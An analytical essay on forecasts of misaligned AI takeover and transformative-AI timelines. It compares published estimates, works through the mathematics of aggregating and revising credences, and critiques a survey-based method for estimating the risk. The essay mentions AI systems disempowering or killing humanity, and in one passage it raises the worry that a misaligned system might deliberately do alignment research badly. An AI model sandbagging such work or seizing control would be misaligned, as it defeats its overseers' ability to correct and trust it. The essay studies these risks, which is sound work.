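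A standard formula gives an idea of the cost. If the errors of n forecasters all have the same size and the same correlation r with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Eleven forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.7 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only 1.8. Nobody knows the real correlation. The wide spread of their estimates shows that they didn't simply copy one another, but it doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because estimates can be far apart and still all be too high or all be too low.

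Samotsvety met to update its AGI timelines on 21 January 2023, after Epoch AI asked for new numbers for its review. Samotsvety (2023) used a much more specific definition of AGI than before: a system that can pass for human under determined questioning, when the human it competes against is in the top 5% and can consult experts. Future Matters reports a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. Epoch AI rated the forecast the best of those based on judgement.

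Four months earlier, the group had given a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, or by about 2042. Some of the increase from 32% to 50% may reflect an easier question rather than a change of mind, because the definition had also changed. A machine could pass a very hard conversational test without being able to replace most human labour.

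## How far the authors expected more thought to move their estimates

Samotsvety's estimates changed within four months. When Lifland published his own estimates, he tried to predict how far they might move with more thought. He gave ranges of 10% to 90% for takeover and 60% to 90% for TAI, but didn't say whether he saw, for example, a 1% or a 30% chance of ending up outside them. He also didn't say whether his takeover estimate was as likely to end up at 90% as at 30%.

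The 35% estimate for takeover is closer to the bottom of its range (10% to 90%), while the 80% estimate for TAI is closer to the top of its range (60% to 90%).

The bottom of the takeover range is also much easier to reach than the top. If Lifland changed only his answer on disempowerment, from 80% to 23%, his total would fall to 10%. Reaching 90%, even with TAI at 90%, would mean raising all five of his other steps to 100%, including the last one, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. If he left that step at 95%, his total could be no higher than 85.5%. He probably chose 90% as a round number without checking it against the six steps.

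### Why an estimate should equal the average of its possible successors

A range can conflict with the estimate inside it. Suppose someone is about to think hard about takeover and expects to finish at one of several credences, q₁, q₂ and so on. They give these outcomes the probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to one. Their probability of takeover today is then:

P(takeover) = w₁ × P(takeover | finish at q₁) + w₂ × P(takeover | finish at q₂) + …

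If they trust their future thinking, then finding out today that it will finish at q₁ should make them adopt q₁ at once. Each conditional probability therefore equals the matching q:

credence today = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … = expected later credence

The rule applies only when people trust their future judgment. Someone who plans to spend a month among very persuasive pessimists, and expects to be persuaded too far, can predict a higher estimate next month without adopting it now. The rule also applies better to new evidence than to new thought, because a perfect reasoner would already have finished thinking. It is still a useful test for ordinary people. Anyone whose estimate is 35%, but who expects it to average 50% after more thought, should ask why they are still at 35%.

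Lifland's numbers pass the test if he gave the right weights to the outcomes. In the simplest case, only the endpoints of each range are possible, and w is the probability of finishing at 90%:

35 = 90w + 10(1 − w), so w = 25/80 = 31%

80 = 90w + 60(1 − w), so w = 20/30 = 67%

Lifland would then have a 69% chance of losing 25 points on takeover and a 31% chance of gaining 55, which balance. On TAI he would have a two-thirds chance of gaining 10 points and a one-third chance of losing 20, which also balance. He could therefore think that his takeover estimate will probably fall and his TAI estimate will probably rise, without having a reason to change either today.

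Many less extreme patterns have the same average. For example, a 68% chance of staying at 35%, a 22% chance of falling to 10% and a 10% chance of rising to 90% would also fit his takeover range. Because he attached no probabilities to the range, it fits both someone who expects more thought to change his mind completely, as in the first pattern, and someone who expects to stay where he is, as in the second.

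The rule also limits how likely a large increase can be. If a person with credence p has a chance c of later reaching at least k times p, those outcomes contribute at least c × k × p to the probability-weighted average of their possible later credences. That average must equal p, so c cannot exceed 1/k. Carlsmith applied this limit to people who dismiss AI risk, arguing that nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their credence later doubling, or more than a 10% chance to it growing tenfold. MacAskill, at 3%, could give at most a 9% chance to reaching Lifland's 35%. Thorstad, at 0.00002%, could give at most one chance in 50,000 to reaching 1%.

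Soon after publishing his 5% estimate, Carlsmith more than doubled it. By this rule, he should have thought beforehand that the chance of such a large increase was at most 50%. He advised adopting the better number and admitting that the old one was wrong, rather than staying closer to 5%. His reason was that when people make a first estimate, they rarely think carefully about how it might change.

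New evidence can also be more likely to raise an estimate than to lower it. Lifland's figures imply an 80% chance that his takeover estimate will rise. It should rise to about 44% if TAI arrives and no takeover has happened yet, and fall to zero if the century ends without TAI. Since 80% of 44% is 35%, the average equals his current estimate. Someone who thinks takeover unlikely can therefore expect to become more worried for a while, provided the expected increase is small enough for the chance of a fall to balance it.

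### What "too low, with 90% confidence" means

Lifland was also 90% confident that MacAskill's 3% estimate for takeover was too low, and 85% confident that 33% was too low for TAI. He had to define "too low" because, whether or not takeover happens, the outcome won't show what the right credence was in 2022.

He defined being Z% confident that an estimate is too low as having Z% credence that an ideal reasoning process, using today's evidence, would reach a higher one. He roughly pictured this process as a group of many very reasonable people (perhaps 100), such as forecasters with great track records, and many open-minded experts. The group spends something like 1,000 years working out its combined best guess while time stops for everyone else. He admitted that people often define this kind of confidence poorly and misread it, but chose to use "as many made-up numbers as possible for transparency".

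He first added that MacAskill must always be 50% confident in any such claim about his own figure, since a best guess should be as likely to be too high as too low. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter, showed that this was wrong. A credence of 3% is compatible with a 90% chance that the ideal group would end near 0% and a 10% chance that it would end at 30%:

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 30% = 3%

MacAskill could therefore be 90% confident that his estimate was too high and still have no reason to lower it. Lifland withdrew the claim. He had mistakenly treated an estimate as the median of the estimates that more thought might lead to, when the rule requires it to be the mean. The median and mean often differ for small probabilities, because an estimate of 3% can fall by only 3 percentage points but can rise by 97.

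MacAskill could also be confident that 3% was too low and still keep it as his estimate. If he expected a 95% chance of ending at 3.1% and a 5% chance of ending at 1.1%, he would be 95% confident that 3% was too low, but the average would still be 3%. He could then agree with Lifland's statement word for word, because being confident that an estimate is too low doesn't require thinking it is far too low. They disagree about what the ideal group would conclude on average, which Lifland expects to be 35% and MacAskill expects to be 3%.

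Even that comparison assumes that MacAskill was trying to predict such a group's estimate. After talking to reviewers of his draft, Lifland thought MacAskill's credences were between independent impressions and all-things-considered views. The imagined group would take everyone's views into account, so part of the gap between the two men's estimates might disappear if both answered the same question.

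### The ranges and the confidence levels describe different processes

Lifland's 85% confidence about TAI leaves a 15% chance that the ideal group would end at or below 33%. If his own estimate is to remain 80%, the other outcomes must have a high average. Even if the 15% all lies exactly at 33%, the average of the rest, x, must satisfy:

0.85x + 0.15 × 33% = 80%, so x = 88%

If the low outcomes average less than 33%, x must be higher still, reaching 94% if they are all zero. But Lifland put the top of his range on reflection at 90%. His two statements can both hold only if he expects almost every favourable outcome to be close to the top of that range.

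The low outcomes are a clearer conflict. They give a 15% chance to ending at or below 33%, far below the 60% at the bottom of the range. On takeover, his 90% confidence leaves a 10% chance of ending at or below 3%, although his range stops at 10%. (The averages cause no trouble on takeover, where the other outcomes need to average only about 39%.)

One explanation is that the ranges and confidence levels describe two different processes. The range covers Lifland's own further thinking and conversations, presumably over months or years, while the confidence level covers a large group working for a millennium. More thought can move an estimate further, so the longer process should have a wider spread of possible results, though both should have the same average if he trusts both. If this explanation is right, the range of 60% to 90% greatly understates how far he thought his TAI estimate might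 be from the one the group would reach.

Alternatively, he may have left some probability outside his ranges. He wrote that he "could see ending up" between two numbers, which doesn't rule out ending up elsewhere. But 15% would be a lot to leave outside one end of a range.

The catastrophe clause makes the averages easier to reconcile. Lifland's 80% is conditional on no earlier disaster stopping AI, while he inferred the 33% from MacAskill's probabilities for four paths the world might take, including catastrophe. If the chance of such a disaster is 10%, Lifland's comparable figure is 72%, and the favourable outcomes need to average only 79%. The 15% chance of an estimate at or below 33% is still outside the range.

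### Whether ideal reflection would end near certainty

Finnveden pointed out that the group might carry out today's research programmes to see whether they worked. Lifland then ruled out gathering new evidence, though he found the boundary hard to draw. William Kiely, another commenter, liked the definition but asked whether the group could still use its 1,000 years to discover arguments about alignment that nobody on Earth had thought of. If so, he expected it to reach an answer much closer to 0% or 100% than Lifland's 35%. Lifland's 90% confidence might then be too high even if 35% was a reasonable estimate.

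Under the expected-credence rule, Lifland's confidence that 3% is too low should depend on how certain the group would become. If the group always became certain, it would have to end at 100% in 35% of cases and at 0% in the other 65% to average 35%. Lifland should then be only 35% confident that 3% is too low. More generally, a credence of 35% is compatible with any confidence from about 33% to 100% that 3% is too low. His 90% requires the group to remain quite unsure in most cases, even after a millennium.

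The same assumption makes little difference for TAI. A group that always became certain would end at 100% in 80% of cases. Lifland should therefore be 80% confident that 33% is too low, which is close to the 85% he gave.

Lifland accepted that the group might find new arguments but doubted that they would bring it much closer to certainty. He thought there was "a ton of effectively irreducible uncertainty" in a question as complex as whether AI will take over this century. Takeover may depend on many events that thought alone can't predict, such as who leads a particular company in 2045 or whether an early accident happens in public.

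Kiely replied that 35% might reflect Lifland's ignorance more than any such limit. Soares and Kokotajlo had presumably thought of arguments that Lifland hadn't, and the group might find those or others. Kiely added that Lifland would need less evidence to reach their estimates than to reach MacAskill's. Moving from 35% to Kokotajlo's 65% multiplies the odds by about 3.5, and moving to Soares's 77% multiplies them by about 6, while moving to MacAskill's 3% divides them by about 17. Kiely decided that 90% didn't seem so high after all, though he still wouldn't have been surprised if the group became much more confident in one direction.

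Irreducible uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that the ideal group would become certain, but Kiely's weaker claim is hard to reject. Soares gave 77% and several of Carlsmith's other reviewers gave 2% or less, on mostly the same public evidence. The ideal group's estimate can't be close to both. So some careful people must be far from the answer that today's evidence supports, and Lifland couldn't be sure he wasn't one of them.

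Thinking alone also seems to help more with some steps than with others. A group that thought for 1,000 years might make real progress on whether certain training methods tend to produce power-seeking systems, but far less on how governments will react to an accident decades from now. For that reason, Lifland's answers on alignment difficulty and timelines might move a long way while his answer on high-impact failures stayed uncertain.

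Researchers have tried much shorter versions of this process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for example, describes a discussion among 22 generalist forecasters and experts with opposing views, though no real discussion can show where 1,000 years would lead.

### Resilience, and when a range should change a decision

A credence is resilient if the person who holds it expects further thought or evidence to change it little. For example, if you know that one coin is fair and know nothing about another coin's bias, you should give each a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, but only your estimate for the fair coin is resilient. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, your estimate for the fair coin stays at 50%, while your estimate for the other rises to 11/12, or 92%, under Laplace's rule.

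Lifland asked people to say how fragile their published numbers were. He did this in his own review, where he gave humanity a 15% chance of achieving the best possible future if it avoids catastrophe and said that this credence had low resilience. His ranges for takeover and TAI serve the same purpose. The odds rise 81-fold across his takeover range, from 1:9 to 9:1, but only sixfold across his TAI range, so he evidently thought his TAI estimate was far more resilient.

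Resilience makes no difference to a single decision that someone must make now. Suppose takeover would destroy 100 units of value and a precaution that sacrifices 40 would certainly prevent it. At a credence of 35%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 35, so the precaution isn't worth taking. This is true whether the 35% is as firm as the odds on a fair coin or might become 10% or 90% tomorrow, because the expected loss depends only on the average credence.

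The answer changes if there is time to think first. If Lifland could learn which end of his range he would reach before deciding, he would buy the precaution at 90% and do without it at 10%. His expected cost would be:

0.31 × 40 + 0.69 × 10 = 19

That is 16 units less than deciding immediately, so thinking would be worth up to 16 units to him. If his range had been 30% to 39%, thinking would have been worth nothing, since no result could have changed his choice. A wide range is therefore a reason to investigate when the investigation might move the estimate enough to change the choice and the precaution will still be available afterwards. If the precaution works only when people adopt it this year, and the thinking takes ten years, the width of the range doesn't matter.

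Resilience also matters when one uncertainty affects several outcomes. The fair coin has a 25% chance of landing heads twice in a row, but the unknown coin has a 33% chance, because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. Similarly, if many AI systems would be dangerous for the same unknown reason, several are more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

### Putting distributions over Carlsmith's steps

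In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argued that AI forecasters had overestimated the risk because they put a single number on each step and ignored how uncertain those numbers were. He entered the essay in a contest run by the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, which offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He assumed that someone would invent AGI, so he left out Carlsmith's timelines step, and he added a step to exclude AI that people deliberately use to cause catastrophe. He then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, he picked one person's answer at random for the first step, another person's for the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers together. About 51% of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

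This result is lopsided because it comes from multiplying six numbers. As with Lifland's own answers, one very low number makes the product low, but the product is high only if all six are high.

Uncertainty about the probability of each step can lower the median of the product without lowering its mean. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to receive 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as if each step had been given 50%.

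Bates got his headline figure of 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds of all 5,000 products, rather than the mean or median of the products. The table compares this figure with those from other ways of using the same survey, including some that Bates and his readers worked out in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*. "Pool" again means taking the geometric mean of the odds.

| Calculation | Probability of catastrophe, given AGI |
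|---|---|
| Pool people's direct estimates of the total | 23.2% |
| Pool the answers to each step, then multiply the six results | 18.7% |
| Take the mean of the 5,000 products | 9.65% |
| Take the median of the 5,000 products | just under 3% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then pool the products | 2.3% |
| Pool the 5,000 products | 1.6% |

The second and last rows use the same answers and the same kind of average, and differ only in whether Bates averaged before or after multiplying the steps. When he pooled the answers to a single step, one person's 99.9%, with odds of 999:1, could cancel out another's 0.1%. When he multiplied each person's steps first, a very high answer could no longer make up for a very low one. The first and fifth rows show that people's direct estimates pool to ten times as much as the products of their own answers, so many respondents' answers to the steps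 apparently conflicted with their overall judgement, as Garfinkel's had.

Several readers objected that 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe if the 5,000 products describe worlds we might live in. The first version of the results gave a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points (0.076 × 35%) to the overall probability, which would put it above 1.6%. If the products describe possible worlds, the overall probability is their mean, 9.65%, for the same reason that a credence must equal the average of the credences it might later become.

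A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation illustrated the point with a bet in which your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Pressing a button pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so pressing it gains $5 on average. Pooling the odds instead gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to refuse a good bet.

Bates answered that he only slightly preferred pooled odds and that the choice of average mattered less than the distribution. He had taken his method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. Looking at the distribution resolves that puzzle. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would be no surprise. The same reasoning doesn't apply to AI risk, because the quantity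 being estimated is already a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is the average, 18%.

The method therefore gives Lifland no reason to lower his 35%. If he replaced his 80% for disempowerment with an equal chance of 60% and 100%, his overall estimate would be either 26% or 44%, which still average 35%. Doubt about the steps would lower his overall estimate only if it led him to lower his average estimate for one of them, or if he had overlooked how they depend on one another.

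That dependence is also a serious problem for the artificial forecasts, because Bates treated the steps as unrelated when he mixed answers from different people. If an optimist gives low answers throughout and a pessimist gives high ones, shuffling their answers lowers the mean, just as ignoring the link between two steps turned 41% into 25% in the earlier example about controlling AI. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" to such correlations. He found some sign of them in his survey, where five people gave one answer below 10% and another five gave between two and four such answers each, but he didn't think this was enough to overturn his conclusion.

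The few low answers pull the pooled figure down a lot. When Bates removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, it rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Only the disempowerment step then had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. He thought a narrower spread was implausible, since even a clinical trial of a cancer drug often leaves great doubt about how well the drug works. That is a reason to keep some low possibilities, but it doesn't show that the lowest answers were the right ones to keep.

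The method also cannot test Carlsmith's steps themselves. Another reader repeatedly drew six random probabilities between 10% and 90% and found that their product averaged about 1.5%. Multiplying six answers that average 50% gives a low total even if the answers contain no information about AI. Bates had looked for other numerical models and found only Carlsmith's and the reviews of it. As a check, he cut the model to four steps, which hardly changed the pooled figure but made very low totals somewhat less common. He agreed that uncertainty about the argument's structure needed a separate study.

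Bates advised preparing separate plans for a high-risk and a low-risk world and spending much more on finding out which one we live in. He compared this to buying a house in a neighbourhood where one electrician did bad work. If that electrician wired your house, it has a 50% chance of catching fire each year; otherwise, the chance is 1%. Finding out who did the wiring would be better than insuring against the average risk. For AI, Bates thought the most informative question was whether people could contain a system that tried to disempower them. The self-described experts gave 76% to disempowerment and the whole group gave 57%, which accounts for most of the difference between their totals.

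This advice assumes that research could uncover the missing facts. One reader imagined two people who both put the chance of doom at 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on an actual coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Research could greatly change the second person's estimate but not the first's, yet both would write 50% on a survey. Bates's distribution shows how much 42 people disagreed, but it can't distinguish these two cases because he asked each person for only one number per step. Some respondents told him that their real answer had two peaks.

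## Individual authors' estimates and their revisions

Named authors usually publish more than the one number per step that Bates collected from his respondents. They specify which event they are estimating, and some have revised their estimates years later.

The table below adds six people's estimates of AI risk to those above. Toby Ord gave his 10% in a 2020 book on existential risk. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, published his figures in April 2023. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt work at Redwood Research. Matthew Adelstein blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog. Scott Alexander's numbers come from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026).

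| Author and date | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate | Author's own range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within 100 years | None | About 10% | Up to three times higher or lower |
| Ord, 2026 | TAI | 2038 | None | 50% | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years from 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 65% | None |
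| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | More than 10% | None |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover | This century | None | 3% | None |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Faster-than-exponential economic growth | This century | None | 30% | None |
| Lifland, September 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | No earlier catastrophe | 35% | 10% to 90% |
| Lifland, September 2022 | TAI | 2100 | No earlier catastrophe | 80% | 60% to 90% |
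| Christiano, April 2023 | AI takeover | None | None | 22% | None |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI | None | 20% | None |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 10 years after powerful AI | None | 46% | None |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Literal human extinction | 300 years after takeover | AI takeover | About 25% | None |
| Adelstein, 2025 | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | None | None | 2.6% | None |
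| Alexander, 2026 | The first AIs that humans could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity | None | Companies keep up their current safety efforts | 20% | None |
| Alexander, 2026 | AGI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | No global catastrophe or international pause | 50% | None |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | About 2036 | None | About 35% | None |

Christiano's three figures are easy to confuse. In 2023 newspapers reported that he saw a 50% chance of doom, which is close to his 46% for a ruined future but more than twice his 22% for takeover. The 46% is made up of the 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for mistakes like creating a permanent dystopia. He also warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure of precision, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

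Alexander's 20% also leaves out some kinds of misaligned takeover. If the first unstoppable AIs do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. That adds 24 percentage points (80% × 30%), for a total of 44%. The 24 points cover AIs that are only partly misaligned and take control without killing everyone, but also dictators, bioweapons and nuclear war. His probability of misaligned takeover, as defined here, is therefore between 20% and 44%.

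Several of these authors estimate the risk of death separately from the risk of takeover. Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive at the time of a takeover to die, and Shlegeris mostly agrees. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by Greenblatt's figures gives roughly an 18% chance that a given person dies because of a takeover in the next ten years, and a 9% chance that humanity eventually goes extinct because of one. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, because keeping them alive would take very little of its resources.

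### Dividing takeover by TAI

MacAskill never published a probability for TAI. Lifland got the 33% by adding two probabilities from an endnote by MacAskill, 30% for faster-than-exponential growth and 3% for takeover. Lifland took the 30% to mean mostly futures with TAI. Adding the two assumes that TAI leads to one or the other. TAI could also cause a nuclear war, or arrive without making growth accelerate, so MacAskill's real figure may have been higher.

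If we take MacAskill's 33% estimate for TAI at face value, his implied risk of takeover given TAI is 9%, compared with Lifland's 44%. Lifland's overall takeover estimate is almost 12 times MacAskill's because his TAI estimate is 2.4 times as high and his risk given TAI is 4.8 times as high.

| | With MacAskill's 9% risk given TAI | With Lifland's 44% risk given TAI |
|---|---|---|
| With MacAskill's 33% for TAI | 3% | 14% |
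| With Lifland's 80% for TAI | 7% | 35% |

Persuading MacAskill only about timelines would raise his estimate from 3% to 7%, while persuading him only about the risk given transformative AI would raise it to 14%. On a ratio scale, timelines account for a little over a third of the disagreement and risk given transformative AI accounts for the rest. In percentage points, the split depends on which change comes first.

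Part of the remaining difference between MacAskill's and Lifland's estimates may come from how each expects a takeover to happen. MacAskill wrote in the same endnote that most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Lifland thought that only a small part of his own 35% depended on such a war. He granted that the claim might be technically true under a loose definition of cold war, but thought it gave the wrong impression of how a takeover would most likely happen.

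The same division works for other authors, although their deadlines and definitions differ.

| Author | TAI, or the nearest thing the author estimated | Takeover | Takeover given TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Lifland, 2022 | 80% | 35% | 44% |
| Ord, 2020 | about 50% | about 10% | about 20% |
| MacAskill, 2022 | about 33% | 3% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 5% | 8% |
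| Adelstein, 2025 | 90% | 2.6% | 3% |

Ord's 50% is his summary of expert opinion on the chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. The probabilities of TAI differ by less than a factor of three, while the risks given TAI differ by a factor of almost 30. MacAskill's 9% risk given TAI is close to Carlsmith's original 8%, so in 2022 MacAskill's timelines were more unusual than his view of how dangerous the technology would be. If Carlsmith still put the probability of capable AI at 65% when he raised his total risk estimate above 10%, his risk given capable AI had risen above 15%.

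### A low estimate that doesn't depend on late dates

MacAskill and Adelstein reached almost the same total, but Adelstein expects superintelligent AI and thinks people will probably handle it. His 2.6% is the product of five numbers:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026

His estimate starts with the probability that people build superintelligent agents at all. He gives a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods then fail too. If both fail, he gives a 40% chance that people don't shut the project down after an early near-miss, and then an 80% chance that the AI can kill or disempower everyone.

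Adelstein's low estimate is more useful than a bare claim that the risk is negligible, because critics can see which number to dispute. The third number, a 30% chance that the sophisticated methods fail, looks the most doubtful. If ordinary training has already failed, alignment is probably harder than Adelstein expected, which would make the sophisticated methods more likely to fail too. Raising the 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%, still far below Lifland's estimate. Most of the remaining difference comes from Adelstein's optimism about ordinary training and near-misses.

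Adelstein listed reasons to be more worried than he was, including that he was much more confident of a good outcome than many people he respected, such as Alexander and Lifland. An estimate that accounted for these reasons would presumably be higher than 2.6%, but he kept that number.

### How much effort the authors expect

Estimates also differ because each includes a forecast of what people will do about the risk. Christiano's 22% estimate for AI takeover consists of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that AI builds. When asked about a world in which nobody tried to prevent takeover, he raised the 15% to about 50%. If that neglect continued indefinitely, he thought the chance might be 80% to 90%, although he doubted that the scenario was fully coherent.

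Alexander also estimated 50% for a world with little safety effort, which he defines as one where companies pursue safety only as far as normal commercial incentives push them. His 20% estimate is for the amount of safety work they actually do. Much of his hope comes from AI doing alignment research. If an AI that can solve alignment arrives before any AI that could overpower humanity, developers can run millions of copies of it on the problem. His main worries are that alignment may be unusually hard to automate, because it involves philosophical questions with few clear right answers, and that a misaligned system might deliberately do the work badly.

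The two men therefore expect effort to remove more than half of the danger. Someone who agreed with them about the technology and accepted their 50%, but expected competition to make companies cut corners, would need a much higher estimate. A low estimate also doesn't imply that safety work is unnecessary, since its author may be counting on that work.

Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before AI becomes unstoppable. He noticed that if a pause removed the risk entirely, this should lower his 20% risk estimate to 12%. He left it at 20% partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already fairly safe, where AI arrives slowly and with plenty of warning. His other reason was that a pause mostly delays the danger, and delay doesn't lower an estimate that has no deadline.

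A pause would matter more with a deadline of 2100, because Alexander thinks a good one could delay AI by 20 to 50 years, enough to push some takeovers past that date. He also conceded that he might be too attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low. His actual estimates were a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it with the possibility of one, and he rounded both to 20%.

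### Who has moved, and why

Most revisions since 2022 concern dates. In 2022, Lifland gave TAI a 10% to 15% chance by 2032. His median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, when he, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. He later moved it to about 2035, while Kokotajlo moved his from 2028 to 2030. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

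Both reversed direction in the spring. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, putting Lifland's at roughly 2033 or 2034.

Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts mainly because of faster progress on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland changed his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so a good part of his shift of well over a year came from a judgement about one model rather than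 from the measured trend. He also gave some weight to the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents, and to company researchers who kept predicting automated research even sooner than he did.

Other forecasters revised their dates in the same pattern. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts forecasts from 13 researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Between 2023 and 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, many moved them later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart stretches some people's definitions to make the forecasts comparable, so the direction of the revisions is more reliable than the exact dates.

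This agreement is weaker evidence than 15 independent opinions would be. The forecasters watch the same models and the same METR graph, and some openly defer to one another. Alexander, for example, mostly defers to the AI Futures team, and he prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's partly because he finds Lifland's worldview more convincing in conversation. His AGI estimates of 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 should therefore count as less than a full independent estimate.

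Ord's dates have changed greatly since his book. In 2026 he put the median for TAI at 2038 and argued that forecasters should keep a wide distribution, because so many well-informed people disagree and most of them are unsure. Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, considered 2028 the most likely year for AGI but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Ord did not give a new risk estimate with his new dates. If he kept the old risk of about 20% given TAI and put the probability of TAI by 2100 a little below 90%, his overall risk estimate would rise from 10% to about 17%.

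MacAskill has not given a new point estimate, but in 2025 he described the existential risk from AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". This range includes both his earlier estimate of 3% and Lifland's 35%, so it doesn't show whether his estimate has changed. He apparently considers even a risk of a few per cent high, which not everyone who quoted the 3% had understood.

Estimates of takeover change less often because there is much less to measure. METR can publish a new time horizon whenever a company releases a model, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close developers are to solving alignment. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said he was "just generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well". He had built a simple model in which success depends on how much computation a company uses for alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. He thought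 it would be of little use without a reliable way to estimate whether a given training process produces the intended goals.

Some people have nevertheless changed their estimates a lot. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reported a fivefold rise from 3.38% to 17.42% in a little over a year. By the rule in the previous part, he should have thought beforehand that such a rise had less than a one in five chance. One case proves little about the rule, since unlikely changes do occur and people who experience them are more likely to write about them. But giving the first estimate to two decimal places plainly overstated how settled it was.

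### Why the 2100 deadline matters less than it did

In 2022, choosing 2100 as the deadline made a large difference to MacAskill, who apparently put two thirds of his probability on TAI arriving later or never. It makes much less difference to someone with a median in the 2030s. Even Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a well-known defender of later dates, gave 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. If capable AI probably arrives by then, there are at least 50 years left for a takeover to happen before the deadline, and the first factor in the calculation is already close to one:

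P(takeover by 2100) ≈ P(takeover | capable AI)

Earlier dates alone can't raise Lifland's estimate very far. If he became certain of TAI by 2100 and kept the same risk given TAI, his 35% would rise to 44%. His median date moved much earlier between 2022 and 2026, but a median can move by decades while the probability by 2100 hardly changes. In the 2026 AI Futures forecasts, his 80% interval for superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than TAI, still ran from 2028 to 2165, and Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to 2195. Both therefore gave a more than 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2100 or never.

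The clause about earlier catastrophes also matters less when TAI is close. Alexander guessed that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline, or roughly 0.5% a year in total. At that rate, a forecaster who expects TAI in ten years would lower the probability by about 5% to account for such disasters, and one who expects it in 70 years would lower it by about 30%.

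Earlier dates can still affect the overall estimate through the second factor, the risk given TAI. If TAI arrives in 2029, researchers will have had less time to work on alignment and governments less time to make rules than if it arrives in 2060. A forecaster whose median moves earlier may therefore have good reason to raise their estimate of that risk. Lifland's 44% was an average over TAI arriving at any time this century, so he can't simply apply it to a distribution with much more weight on the next ten years.

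Estimates for a nearer date show the differences within this group more clearly. Shlegeris's 35% covers about ten years, while Lifland's 35% covered 78. If Shlegeris gave capable AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, his 35% would imply a 70% risk of takeover once it arrived. If he put that risk at 44%, as Lifland did, he would need to be 80% confident that capable AI would arrive within the decade. Either way, he is considerably more pessimistic about the near future than Lifland was in 2022, and his estimate for 2100 must be at least 35%.

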